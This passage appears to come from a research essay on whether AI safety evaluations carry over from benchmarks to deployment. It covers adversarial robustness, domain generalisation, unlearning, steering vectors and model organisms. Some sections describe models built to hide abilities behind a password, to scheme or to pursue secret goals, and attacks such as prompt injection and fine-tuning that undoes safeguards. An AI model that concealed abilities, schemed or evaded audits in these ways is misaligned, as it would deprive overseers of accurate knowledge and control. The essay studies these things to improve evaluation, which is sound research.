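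All 13 models improved, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-32B barely improved, from 0.462 to 0.443, because most of its failures came from users who directly asked for confidential information or biased decisions, and the label on tool results does nothing about such requests. GPT-oss-120B went from 0.481, one of the worst scores, to zero. The results support adding the safeguards to another model in a similar environment, but they are weaker evidence for an agent with very different tools, because all the scenarios used the same five simulated tools. To predict how much the safeguards would help, a developer would first have to find out how many of the agent's failures come from outside text and how many from its users.

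## Robustness training: from artificial to natural changes

Researchers have retested image classifiers in new settings for longer than they have retested language models, so classifiers provide the most evidence on whether rankings hold when the setting changes. Many methods that made classifiers robust in one test failed in the next, but rankings of classifiers by ordinary accuracy often stayed almost the same on new images.

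### Defences against small changes to pixels

In the standard test of robustness, an attacker knows the classifier's weights and may change each pixel value by a small amount. The attacker calculates a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, then changes the pixels to increase that error and repeats.

A defence can score well in this test by making the gradient useless, even if the classifier still mislabels slightly altered images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and found seven that relied on this effect. Some of the seven first cleaned the image with a step that has no usable gradient. The researchers ran that step as usual but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Others altered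 the image at random, so they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

The two remaining defences used adversarial training. The standard version, from Madry and colleagues (2018), kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. Four of the broken defences, tested on the same benchmark with the same limit on pixel changes, each kept 9% or less.

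Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a failed attack isn't evidence of robustness. One is that an attacker who can't see the weights does better than one who can. Another is that an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails. A tester can check for both with little effort before believing a high score.

Croce and Hein retested many more defences in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Their AutoAttack runs four different attacks and counts the model as wrong on an image if any of them succeeds. For 48 of 49 models, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight.

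For 25 of these models, the benchmark (CIFAR-10) and the limit on pixel changes were the same, so their places can be compared.

| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Claimed place | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Place under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest claim | 68.7% | 1 | 36.5% | 17 |
| Second-highest claim | 66.9% | 2 | 26.9% | 22 |
| Third-highest claim | 62.5% | 3 | 59.5% | 1 |
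| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 17 | 44.0% | 10 |

Separate papers reported that sixteen defences beat standard adversarial training, but seven of these defences did worse than it under AutoAttack. The papers had used different attacks, so differences between their results partly reflected differences between the attacks.

One cause of the inflated claims is simple arithmetic. A classifier gives each label a score, and most attacks try to increase a measure of error called cross-entropy. When the classifier is extremely confident in the right label, the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's decisions but can stop such an attack. One of the attacks in AutoAttack therefore aims for one wrong label at a time and increases a ratio instead:

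−(z_y − z_t) / (z_1 − (z_3 + z_4)/2)

Here z_y is the score of the right label, z_t is the score of the wrong label the attack targets, and z_1, z_3 and z_4 are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. The defence with the highest claimed robustness kept 71.4% accuracy against an attack based on cross-entropy and 37.5% against the one based on this ratio.

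AutoAttack has itself become a benchmark. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to score more than 120 defences. Developers could build a defence that defeats only AutoAttack's four attacks, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. The same pattern has since appeared in research on language models, where Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that many defences failed once attackers could adapt.

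### From artificial to natural changes

Most classifiers face unfamiliar lighting, angles and backgrounds more often than they face attackers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* whether robustness to artificial changes helps with natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of them built with a method for improving robustness, under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included blur, simulated fog and adversarial attacks. The natural ones used unaltered images, such as newly collected photographs and neighbouring frames of a video.

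More accurate classifiers tend to do better on any set of images, so the researchers separated robustness from accuracy. They fitted a line, β, that predicts a classifier's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the original ones, using only classifiers without a robustness method. *Effective robustness* is how far a classifier f lies above that line:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on new images − β(accuracy of f on original images)

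*Relative robustness*, τ, is a classifier's accuracy on the new images with the method minus its accuracy on them without it. It can be negative even when effective robustness is positive. Suppose a method lowers a classifier's accuracy from 76% to 70% on the original images and from 64% to 60% on the new ones. If ordinary classifiers with 70% accuracy on the original images usually get 58% on the new ones, the method's effective robustness is plus two points. But its relative robustness is minus four points, so a developer who wants accuracy on the new images should leave the method out.

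Robustness to artificial changes barely predicted effective robustness on a remade ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. On one video dataset, where each classifier was tested on the frames it handled worst, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. Plain training therefore outperformed adversarial training on these natural changes, reversing their ranking on small artificial ones.

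Training on artificial changes did help with some natural ones. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained classifier was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without that training. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural changes, and the benefit was small. In the best case on the remade ImageNet, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another classifier, trained on 300 times as much data as usual, showed no benefit. These classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about the link between artificial and natural tests than about how robust classifiers are today.

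### How tuning can create a false ranking

Some methods aim at natural changes directly. In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on data from several settings, called domains, and test it in one it has never seen. They might train on images from four hospitals and test on images from a fifth. Plain training pools the data and minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for features that support the same prediction rule in every training domain.

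All these methods have settings that someone must choose, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and used three different ways to choose among them. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy in the unseen domain.

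| How the researchers chose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% |

With fair tuning, the two methods are within about a point of each other. However, tuning IRM on the test domain but plain training on the training domains would give 69.2% against 67.0%, making IRM appear more than two points better. Many earlier papers did not report how settings were chosen, so readers could not rule out this kind of comparison.

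The effect is strongest on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to another. IRM leads by 18 points there in the unfair comparison. It trails by 0.2 points when both methods use the training domains for tuning, and leads by 11.7 when both use the test domain. IRM probably gains so much from the test domain because only images from there show how strongly the model should ignore colour. Colored MNIST also accounts for IRM's whole lead in the last row of the table. On the other six collections, IRM averages about 69.0% and plain training 70.7%.

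Tuning on the test setting can also mislead through luck. Suppose two methods both have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves each measured result by about two points. A researcher who tries 20 settings of one method and reports the best result on the test images will get about 73.7% on average. If the other method gets only one try, the first will seem to lead by nearly four points, but the lead will disappear on fresh images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz guarded against this by choosing settings on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another, and by repeating the whole study three times.

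Testing on fresh images doesn't help if a method was tuned with information that a developer will lack. IRM does reach 70.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST, but nobody could have found the right settings without images from the test domain. Which row of the table applies therefore depends on what data the developer will have. A company with a sample of deployment data can tune on it, so the last row applies, although the company could also train on the sample. A company without such data should use a comparison in which no method had any. The same goes for refusal training if its developers adjusted it until it blocked the jailbreaks in the benchmark, while the rival method was developed without them.

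No specialised method beat plain training by more than a point on average, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Plain training also beat the best published results on four common collections, partly because they used a larger network and varied the training images more. They note that the specialised methods might improve with the same changes, so the result shows that earlier comparisons used weak baselines but doesn't show that the methods can never work.

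### Tests on field data

Artificially coloured digits are very different from the data in real applications. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets in which the change of setting comes from an actual application, and compared plain training with three specialised methods. CORAL makes a model's internal features statistically similar across domains, and Group DRO minimises the error in the domain where it is highest. The scores below are from the new setting. Each dataset has its own measure, and higher is better on all of them.

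| Task and change of setting | Plain training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new camera locations | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Land use, later years, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Plain training scored highest on eight of the ten datasets, but some of the gaps are small compared with the random variation between runs. On the tumour images, for instance, repeated runs of the same method typically differed by six to eight points.

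The toxic comments are the clear exception, and they show that a specialised method can help when it targets the way the model fails. The model does worst on comments that mention a minority group with few training examples, and Group DRO gives more weight to such groups. CORAL and IRM also did well, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to having shown those two methods more examples from the minority groups, so the result is not evidence for either method's central idea.

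Changes can also combine in deployment. On the satellite images of land use, accuracy differed between regions only when the images also came from later years, so separate tests of region and time would not have revealed the problem. But WILDS overstates how often a change of setting lowers accuracy, because its designers chose datasets on which accuracy fell. The paper also describes several realistic changes, such as moving a road-scene detector to new locations, that caused no appreciable drop.

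### The case for stable rankings

After so many failures, it would be natural to conclude that benchmark rankings are worthless outside the benchmark. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, found strong evidence against this. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, the equivalent of about five years of progress, but the order of the classifiers barely changed. A simple formula predicted the new accuracy:

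new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A classifier that scores 80% on the old images should score 68.6% on the new ones, and one that scores 70% should score 57.5%, so the gap between them grows slightly, from 10 points to 11.1. Some classifiers with similar scores did change rank. The one in first place dropped to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, with a margin of error of about a point.

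Later ImageNet classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than earlier classifiers when tested on new images, even though researchers had been tuning on the old images for nearly a decade. If tuning had produced false gains, as it did in domain generalisation, the later classifiers should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new images were just a little harder, and they could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest ones. Tuning probably did less damage here than in domain generalisation because the old and new images were so similar that whatever helped on one set helped on the other.

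*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to many other changes of setting, using more than 3,000 trained models. After a standard rescaling of the accuracies, a straight-line fit to accuracy on the original test explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the remade ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. The linear relationship held for both old and new types of classifier, and across different training set sizes and lengths of training.

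Even so, all these classifiers had learned from ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, removed that common factor by building a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 classes unrelated to ImageNet's and labels taken from web captions instead of human judgement. They trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in the same order, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much as it had on ImageNet.

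This is impressive evidence that ImageNet led researchers towards better architectures in general. It is less reassuring for a developer choosing between two models with similar accuracy, because the nine architectures were landmark designs that varied widely in accuracy. Also, ImageNot shows that architectures keep their ranking when trained from scratch on new data, whereas a finished model usually has to work in a new setting without retraining.

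Recent work has mostly confirmed that scores are less stable than rankings. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet using only captions to choose web images, and ImageNet classifiers did much worse on the new dataset. They argue that people who look at images while selecting them favour stereotypical examples, which are easier to classify. Safety benchmarks may have the same bias if their creators pick requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* adds that ImageNet rankings also stay largely the same under different scoring methods, although finer comparisons, such as the size of a lead, depend on the method.

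A model's ranking on ImageNet doesn't always hold on other datasets or with corrected labels. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly chosen architectures from scratch on several datasets. Those that did well on ImageNet also did well on images of insects, but tended to do badly on a dataset called Powerline. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared accuracy on ImageNet's original labels with accuracy on corrected ones. The two were strongly related among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the better ones. A benchmark may therefore stop ranking models reliably as their scores approach the maximum, and most developers are choosing between models in that range.

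### Common drops and interactions

A change of setting preserves the ranking of methods when it lowers every method's score by about the same amount. Suppose method A trains a classifier on blurred images and the benchmark consists of blurred photographs.

| | Blurred photographs (the benchmark) | Harder photographs, also blurred | Harder photographs from odd angles, not blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
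| Method A | 70% | 58% | 48% |
| Plain training | 62% | 50% | 50% |

Moving to harder blurred photographs costs both methods 12 points, so A keeps its lead of eight. The photographs from odd angles also cost both methods 12 points, but A loses a further 10 because its practice with blur no longer helps. Statisticians call such an unequal loss an *interaction* between method and setting. The effect on the ranking follows from subtraction:

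new lead = old lead − (A's loss − the rival's loss)

For the odd angles, this gives 8 − (22 − 12) = −2. The ranking reverses whenever the difference between the losses is larger than the original lead, regardless of the average loss.

AutoAttack's results on CIFAR-10 show both patterns. Sixteen of the 25 defences lost less than six points, and when those sixteen are ranked alone, none moves more than three places. The other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points and account for nearly all the reordering. The defence with the highest claimed accuracy started 6.2 points ahead of the defence that ranked first under AutoAttack. It then lost 32.3 points while the other lost 3.0, and finished 23.1 points behind.

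The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different kinds of comparison. Recht, Miller and Hardt's teams ranked models by general accuracy, which comes from many abilities useful on almost any set of images. A robustness method adds a gain against a specific failure, and that gain may depend on something the new setting lacks, such as blur or an attack that relies on cross-entropy. Safety methods usually resemble robustness methods in this respect, so the stability of ImageNet rankings is weak evidence that the refusal training that does best on a benchmark will also do best in deployment.

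Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical account of the difference. In their simplified model, the two classes of image form two round clouds of points, and the change of setting moves the clouds closer together, spreads them out and shifts them in a random direction. With enough dimensions, linear classifiers then approximately satisfy

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = k × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve and k is the same for every classifier. If k is 0.7, accuracies of 90% and 95% become about 81.5% and 87.5%, so the order holds. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If an adversary picks the direction after seeing them, the relationship can break down, much as the ranking of two defences can change when attackers choose between two attacks.

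Testers can cause the same problem by using one model to choose hard cases. Taori and colleagues examined ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older classifier, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate classifiers, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. They also cite Swag, a language test built in a similar way. The best model scored 59% when the test was released, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, about the same as a human expert. A safety benchmark built from one model's failures may likewise exaggerate the lead of any model that fails differently.

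Ranking models by general accuracy does not guarantee the same order in a new setting either. Among Miller and colleagues' models that scored 95% on tumour images from familiar hospitals, accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital that nobody had chosen to make models fail. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation between accuracy in the old and new settings can even be negative, so that models that do better in the old one tend to do worse in the new one. This can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and many features that are irrelevant to the right answer. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and relying on those features then causes errors elsewhere.

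The case for rankings is also weaker for today's language models. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, but argues that they may not stay as stable as they were in the ImageNet era. One of his two reasons is that developers train language models on different and often undisclosed data, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. That would help compare capabilities, but it could spoil a comparison of safety methods, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some of them.

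The other reason is that many benchmarks now combine several tasks into one ranking. Suppose a benchmark adds up each model's places on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Two weak models then join, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. A developer choosing between A and B should compare them directly on each task and weight the tasks by how much they matter in deployment.

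Language-model defences show both patterns too. Repeated attempts on Qwen weakened all of Bayoumi and colleagues' defences by about the same amount, so their ranking held. In Shah and colleagues' tests on GPT-OSS-20B, adaptive prompt injection weakened bias-augmented training far more than activation training, and their ranking reversed.

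## How far understanding the mechanism can replace realistic tests

Researchers found these reversals by testing methods again in a new setting, but that isn't always possible. A developer can't give a model to terrorists to see whether unlearning stops them, or test a method on a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer then has to argue from how the method works. The benchmark result should carry over if whatever made the method succeed there will also operate in deployment, but it's hard to know whether it will without testing the method in deployment.

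### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face the same problem when they use animals to find out whether a substance causes cancer in people. The philosopher Daniel Steel analyses it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). The simplest approach, which he calls simple induction, assumes that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this makes ignorance an advantage, because researchers who know little about two populations also know few reasons for doubt. By this rule, a developer who had never looked at how customers use a model would have more reason to trust the benchmark than one who had looked and found differences.

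A better argument would show that the same mechanism operates in both populations. But to show this, researchers seem to need detailed knowledge of how the substance acts in people, and if they had that, they wouldn't need the animals. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that reweighting falls into the circle too. Two populations can differ in how common some feature is, in how strongly the feature changes the effect, or in whether a causal connection exists at all. Reweighting corrects only for how common the feature is. In a simple case, the effect of a method is

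b + g × W

where W is the feature, b is the effect when W is zero, and g is how much each unit of W changes the effect. Suppose that W is the number of earlier turns in a conversation and that, on a benchmark, refusal training prevents 6 − 0.5W harmful replies per hundred requests. With an average of two earlier turns, it prevents five. The product averages eight, so reweighting predicts that the training will prevent two. But if each turn costs a full reply in the product, perhaps because real users lead up to a request more skilfully, the training will add two harmful replies per hundred. To measure g in the product, the developer would have to vary both the training and the length of conversations there, which is the realistic test they were trying to avoid.

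### Comparing only the doubtful stages

Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the stages between cause and effect in the system they can study. They then compare that system with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. An experiment on people would have been unethical, so researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The early chemical steps were similar, but in a later step mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. DNA damage in human cells in the laboratory was also more like the damage in rats. The rat was therefore the better guide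 to the effect on humans, and nobody had to trace the whole process in a living person.

A single comparison can cover many stages if it comes late enough in the process. Suppose the poison affects cancer only by causing a certain kind of DNA damage. If exposure causes this damage in human cells, no earlier difference between rats and humans has blocked the effect. Researchers still have to assume that the damage leads to cancer in humans as it does in rats.

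Khosrowi thinks the method is much less useful for predicting the effects of something new. People had already encountered aflatoxins, so researchers had data on both exposure and cancer in the target population. If a region has never had mosquito nets, researchers can't have data on whether people there hang them over their beds or fish with them. They could still test whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes. They could also ask residents how they would use the nets, although residents may misjudge their own behaviour or have reasons to mislead.

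A safety method that nobody has deployed is like the mosquito nets, but developers have a large advantage because they can study the actual model they plan to release, including its internal stages, instead of a few cells in a dish. Asking the model how it would behave is less promising, because most models' answers in the AISI replays were a poor guide to their behavior.

### Support factors

In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) asks what a cause needs in order to work. She describes a nutrition project in Tamil Nadu, India, that combined feeding, health measures and lessons for pregnant mothers. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh then copied the project. Six years later, carers in the project areas knew more about looking after children than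 carers elsewhere, but malnutrition was just as common. The lessons had worked to some extent, so at least part of the failure must have come after the teaching, and an evaluator who measured only what carers knew would have missed it.

Cartwright writes the causal principle behind such a result as

Y = a + bX + W

where Y is the outcome for one person, X is the policy, and a and W cover everything that acts independently of it. The term b is not a constant. It depends on the person's *support factors*, the other conditions that the policy needs in order to have any effect. An experiment measures the average of b among the people studied. Apart from coincidence, the average will be the same elsewhere only if every combination of support factors is equally common there.

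"Test it somewhere similar" is poor advice unless someone can say which similarities matter. Cartwright criticises a study of families who moved out of poor neighbourhoods. The study limited its conclusions to people in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s who were interested in moving and organised enough to apply. That list seems to contain whatever the researchers thought might matter, and it does not explain why moving helps. A developer who lists the differences between benchmark and deployment can make the same mistake. It is better to start with the conditions the method depends on and check whether they hold in deployment.

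Whether a method works also depends on other causes, including any that arrive with the method. *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy* (Cartwright and Stegenga, 2011) illustrates this with magnets. A desk magnet can't lift a matchstick, however many trials show that magnets work, because the matchstick contains no iron. An industrial magnet can lift a car, but perhaps not if someone has put the magnet's heavy packing case in the boot. Similarly, a developer who adds a monitor to an agent might give the agent wider access to files so that the monitor can run, and that access could do more harm than the monitor prevents.

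They also warn that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. A developer may have excellent evidence that a method works on a benchmark but only a guess that its support factors exist in deployment. Testing the method on another thousand benchmark questions would add no evidence for that guess.

### Does a method remove knowledge or block it?

Both approaches can be applied to the question of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only blocks it, which determines how it will fare in deployment. An unlearned model that scores 25% on four-option questions, the score expected from guessing, may have lost the knowledge or may still have it but be unable to express it. Blocking works only if the weights stay roughly as the developer left them, while removal works only if the answer is missing from whatever the model can read, so the two explanations predict different results in further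 tests.

| What the tester does | If the knowledge is gone | If the knowledge is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on unrelated text | Scores stay low | Scores may recover |
| Trains it on half of the forgotten facts and asks about the rest | Scores on the rest stay low | Scores on the rest recover |
| Trains it on all the forgotten facts | It learns as slowly as a model that never knew them | It learns faster |
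| Puts the answer in the prompt | It can read out the answer | It may still fail |

Training on half of the facts is especially informative, because the model can't learn the other half from texts that don't contain it. The facts must be unrelated enough that the model can't work out one from another. The tester also needs a comparison model that never knew the facts, since any practice with the questions may raise scores a little. Suppose that a model answered 74% of the untaught half correctly before unlearning and 25% after it. Training on the taught half raises this to 52%, while the same training raises the comparison model's score from 25% to 30%. The share of the knowledge that came back is then

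(52 − 30) / (74 − 30) = 50%

At least half of what the questions measure was therefore still in the weights, and longer training might have recovered more.

A failure to recover the knowledge is weaker evidence, because the training may have been too short or of the wrong kind. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, RMU appeared to have removed the knowledge when the model was then trained on arithmetic, but relearning restored so much from so few texts that much of the knowledge had probably never been removed.

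These tests can partly replace realistic ones. They check only one uncertain stage, whether the knowledge is still in the weights. The tester can do this with invented or harmless facts, without carrying out the feared attack, such as months of work by experts with dangerous papers. If two methods score equally well on the benchmark but only one leaves the knowledge in place, that method should do worse after fine-tuning, as circuit breaking did compared with data filtering.

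The argument predicts the size of the difference poorly and can even get the ranking wrong. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression during pretraining held up far better than filtering alone, even though suppression sounds like blocking. "Blocking" is apparently too broad a category, since it covers both shallow changes made after training and changes that shape how a model learns. *Warranting the use of causal claims* warns of the opposite mistake, which is describing a cause so specifically that the description doesn't apply in other settings. For example, a developer who credits a filter's success to its list of English keywords might reuse the list on Hindi texts, where it would remove almost nothing.

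### What steering a model shows

Developers can also look for a mechanism inside the model. One tool is the *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to the model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. If adding a vector makes a model refuse more often, that does not by itself show that the vector is how the model represents refusal, or that it will work the same way in deployment.

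Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that this goes beyond the evidence. Let h be the model's activations, v the vector and α the strength with which researchers add it. The experiment shows that

P(y | do(h := h + αv))

changes with α, where y is the model's behaviour. This makes v a "control handle" for refusals on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the model itself uses v to decide whether to refuse. The vector might combine several concepts, other vectors might work equally well, or v might affect refusals by a route the model doesn't normally take.

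Suppose researchers find a vector v by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, and the harmful prompts are also blunter. The vector will then reflect both harm and bluntness. Adding it to the model's activations could still increase refusals, but a monitor that measured it could miss a harmful request from a polite user. The researchers could separate harm from bluntness only by using prompts in which the two vary independently.

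In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with tool-using agents, restoring activity along the refusal direction worked mostly by making the models stop calling tools. The direction did control behaviour, but restoring it did not bring back the judgement that the models had shown in chat.

Joshi and colleagues would want to see the vector work on new kinds of prompt, affect only the concept in question and combine predictably with other changes to the model. They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could suggest more than the evidence supported. Words such as "encodes" may just be convention, so this pilot study is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings. But loose wording is dangerous in a safety argument, because it suggests that the effect will continue in settings where nobody has tested it.

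### Models built with a known flaw

When a problem is rare or doesn't exist yet, researchers can create a model that has it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other species. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* distinguishes model organisms by purpose.

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | To make the problem as hard as possible for a safety method | A model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password |
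| Natural | To learn whether realistic training could cause the problem | A model that becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task |
| Constructed | To build the feared system directly and study its behaviour | A model trained to scheme |

The main argument for planting a flaw in a model is that researchers then know what an audit should find. If one team gives a model a secret goal, it can check whether another team's auditing method finds it. When the same method finds nothing in an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether the model has no flaw or the method missed one.

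Planted flaws can also imitate problems that today's models don't have. For example, testers can sometimes uncover what a model is hiding by prefilling, which means writing the first words of its reply and letting it continue. This may work well on current models because they don't recognize it. Later models might, so researchers could train a current model to recognize prefilling and then compare prefilling with methods that read activations. The ranking might be the reverse of the one in ordinary models, and it could better predict which methods will work on later models.

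Critics reply that an artificial flaw may be unlike a natural one. A model trained to lie about one secret may have learned only a narrow behaviour, and a detector may succeed by picking up traces of that training. They prefer to test methods on problems that arise in real models, such as evaluation awareness. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) want researchers to choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and to judge methods by their results on those tasks.

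Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task means little unless we can rule out explanations for it that would not carry over to the goal. They are right, but the same objection applies to planted flaws. A natural flaw in a current model has a realistic origin, but the model may be less capable and less suspicious than the one that matters. Researchers can imitate the suspicion when they plant a flaw, but the flaw's origin is then artificial. The better choice depends on which of these differences would affect the methods being compared. For prefilling, it matters most whether the model expects it, so a model that has been taught about prefilling is the better test. For a detector that reads activations, the flaw's origin probably matters more, which favours natural flaws. Natural flaws are also better for open-ended exploration, because an unexpected finding in an artificial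 model may be a side effect of how researchers made it.

Ward hopes that misbehaviour is strictly harder to prevent in a worst-case model than in a real one, so that a method that works on the worst-case model will also work on the real one. A reader objected that relying on this hope is bad security practice, and Ward answered that researchers need good reason to believe the worst case is harder. But the difficulty depends on the method. A password-locked model is very hard to catch by reading its replies, since nothing looks wrong without the password. It could be easy to catch by fine-tuning if a few examples are enough to remove the lock. Success with fine-tuning would then be weak evidence that the method works on a model whose concealment developed gradually throughout training.

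Ward suggests constructing several models by independent routes and trusting the behaviour they have in common. This is better than relying on a single model, but the routes can share a flaw. If every team fine-tunes a finished model on short documents, their agreement can't show what happens when the problem develops during pretraining.

Biologists face a similar trade-off with standardised animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that uniform strains make experiments easier to control and repeat but can represent other animals less well. It notes that some researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again to make them more realistic. It also reports doubts about whether neural networks can be model organisms for animals, with which they share no evolutionary history. This doubt is weaker when one language model stands in for another, since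 the two often have similar architectures and training data.

### Testbeds for problems nobody can grade

A related proposal is to build *testbeds*, problems that resemble a safety problem but are much easier to grade. Aerospace engineers do something similar when they test parts of a rocket in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before launch. Nobody can yet check whether a developer could keep a superhuman model honest on questions that no person can judge. A testbed could check whether the developer can train a model to be honest on questions that a ten-year-old could judge, and whether the model stays honest on questions that only experts can judge. This tests the developer's tools rather than the safety of one model, so a regulator could require it before a dangerous system exists.

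A testbed has to be hard to game. If researchers hide only simple triggers in the test models, a program that searches for simple patterns can find them and still be useless against deception. A testbed should also vary everything that is irrelevant to the analogy. For honesty, this could mean varying the subject, language, style and difficulty of the questions. But deciding what is irrelevant takes some knowledge of how honesty would fail in a superhuman model, which is part of what the testbed is meant to reveal.

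### Validating a procedure or a trained model

A toy experiment can support two claims. One is that a training procedure reliably produces safe models, so running it again at a larger scale will produce another. The other is that a particular trained model is safe, so the developer can release its weights.

If the developer releases the model they tested, the weights stay the same but the surroundings change. What counts as safe may change too. A model that has learned to help the simulated characters in a test environment has not necessarily learned to help real people. If the developer instead trains a new model with the same procedure, the weights are also different, and any change in data, size or environment could affect what the model learns. A procedure that reliably produces safe models in simulations could still produce unsafe ones in the real world.

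The two claims also need very different amounts of evidence. About 300 requests without harm are enough to rule out a 1% rate of harm in one model, but testing a procedure requires repeated training runs, each of which counts as a single trial. If ten runs out of ten produce a safe model, that rules out only failure rates above about 26%, and ruling out 1% would take about 300 runs. Few developers could afford that many runs of a large model, and 300 small runs would support a conclusion only about small runs.

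A theory can partly make up for missing realistic tests if it explains why the safety method should work and the experiments could have proved the theory wrong. The case for trusting the method is much weaker if developers just adjust it until the simulated results look good, because the method may then be fitted to the simulation, as some image classifiers were fitted to the domain used to tune them.

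Most worst-case and constructed models come from procedures that no company would use for a product. Researchers can use them to test a detector or a safeguard, but they provide little evidence about how often normal training causes the flaw. Natural model organisms are a direct way to study that.

### What would show that a toy result carried over

Developers can test this kind of argument on past models. They could alter an older model to imitate what they expected of its successor, rank several safety methods on it, and check whether the methods rank in the same order on the real successor. For prefilling, they would compare an older model that researchers had taught about the trick with a newer one that came to recognise it without being taught. Matching rankings over several generations would be good evidence for using the same approach on the next one, although a sudden change in capabilities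 could still make the rankings differ.

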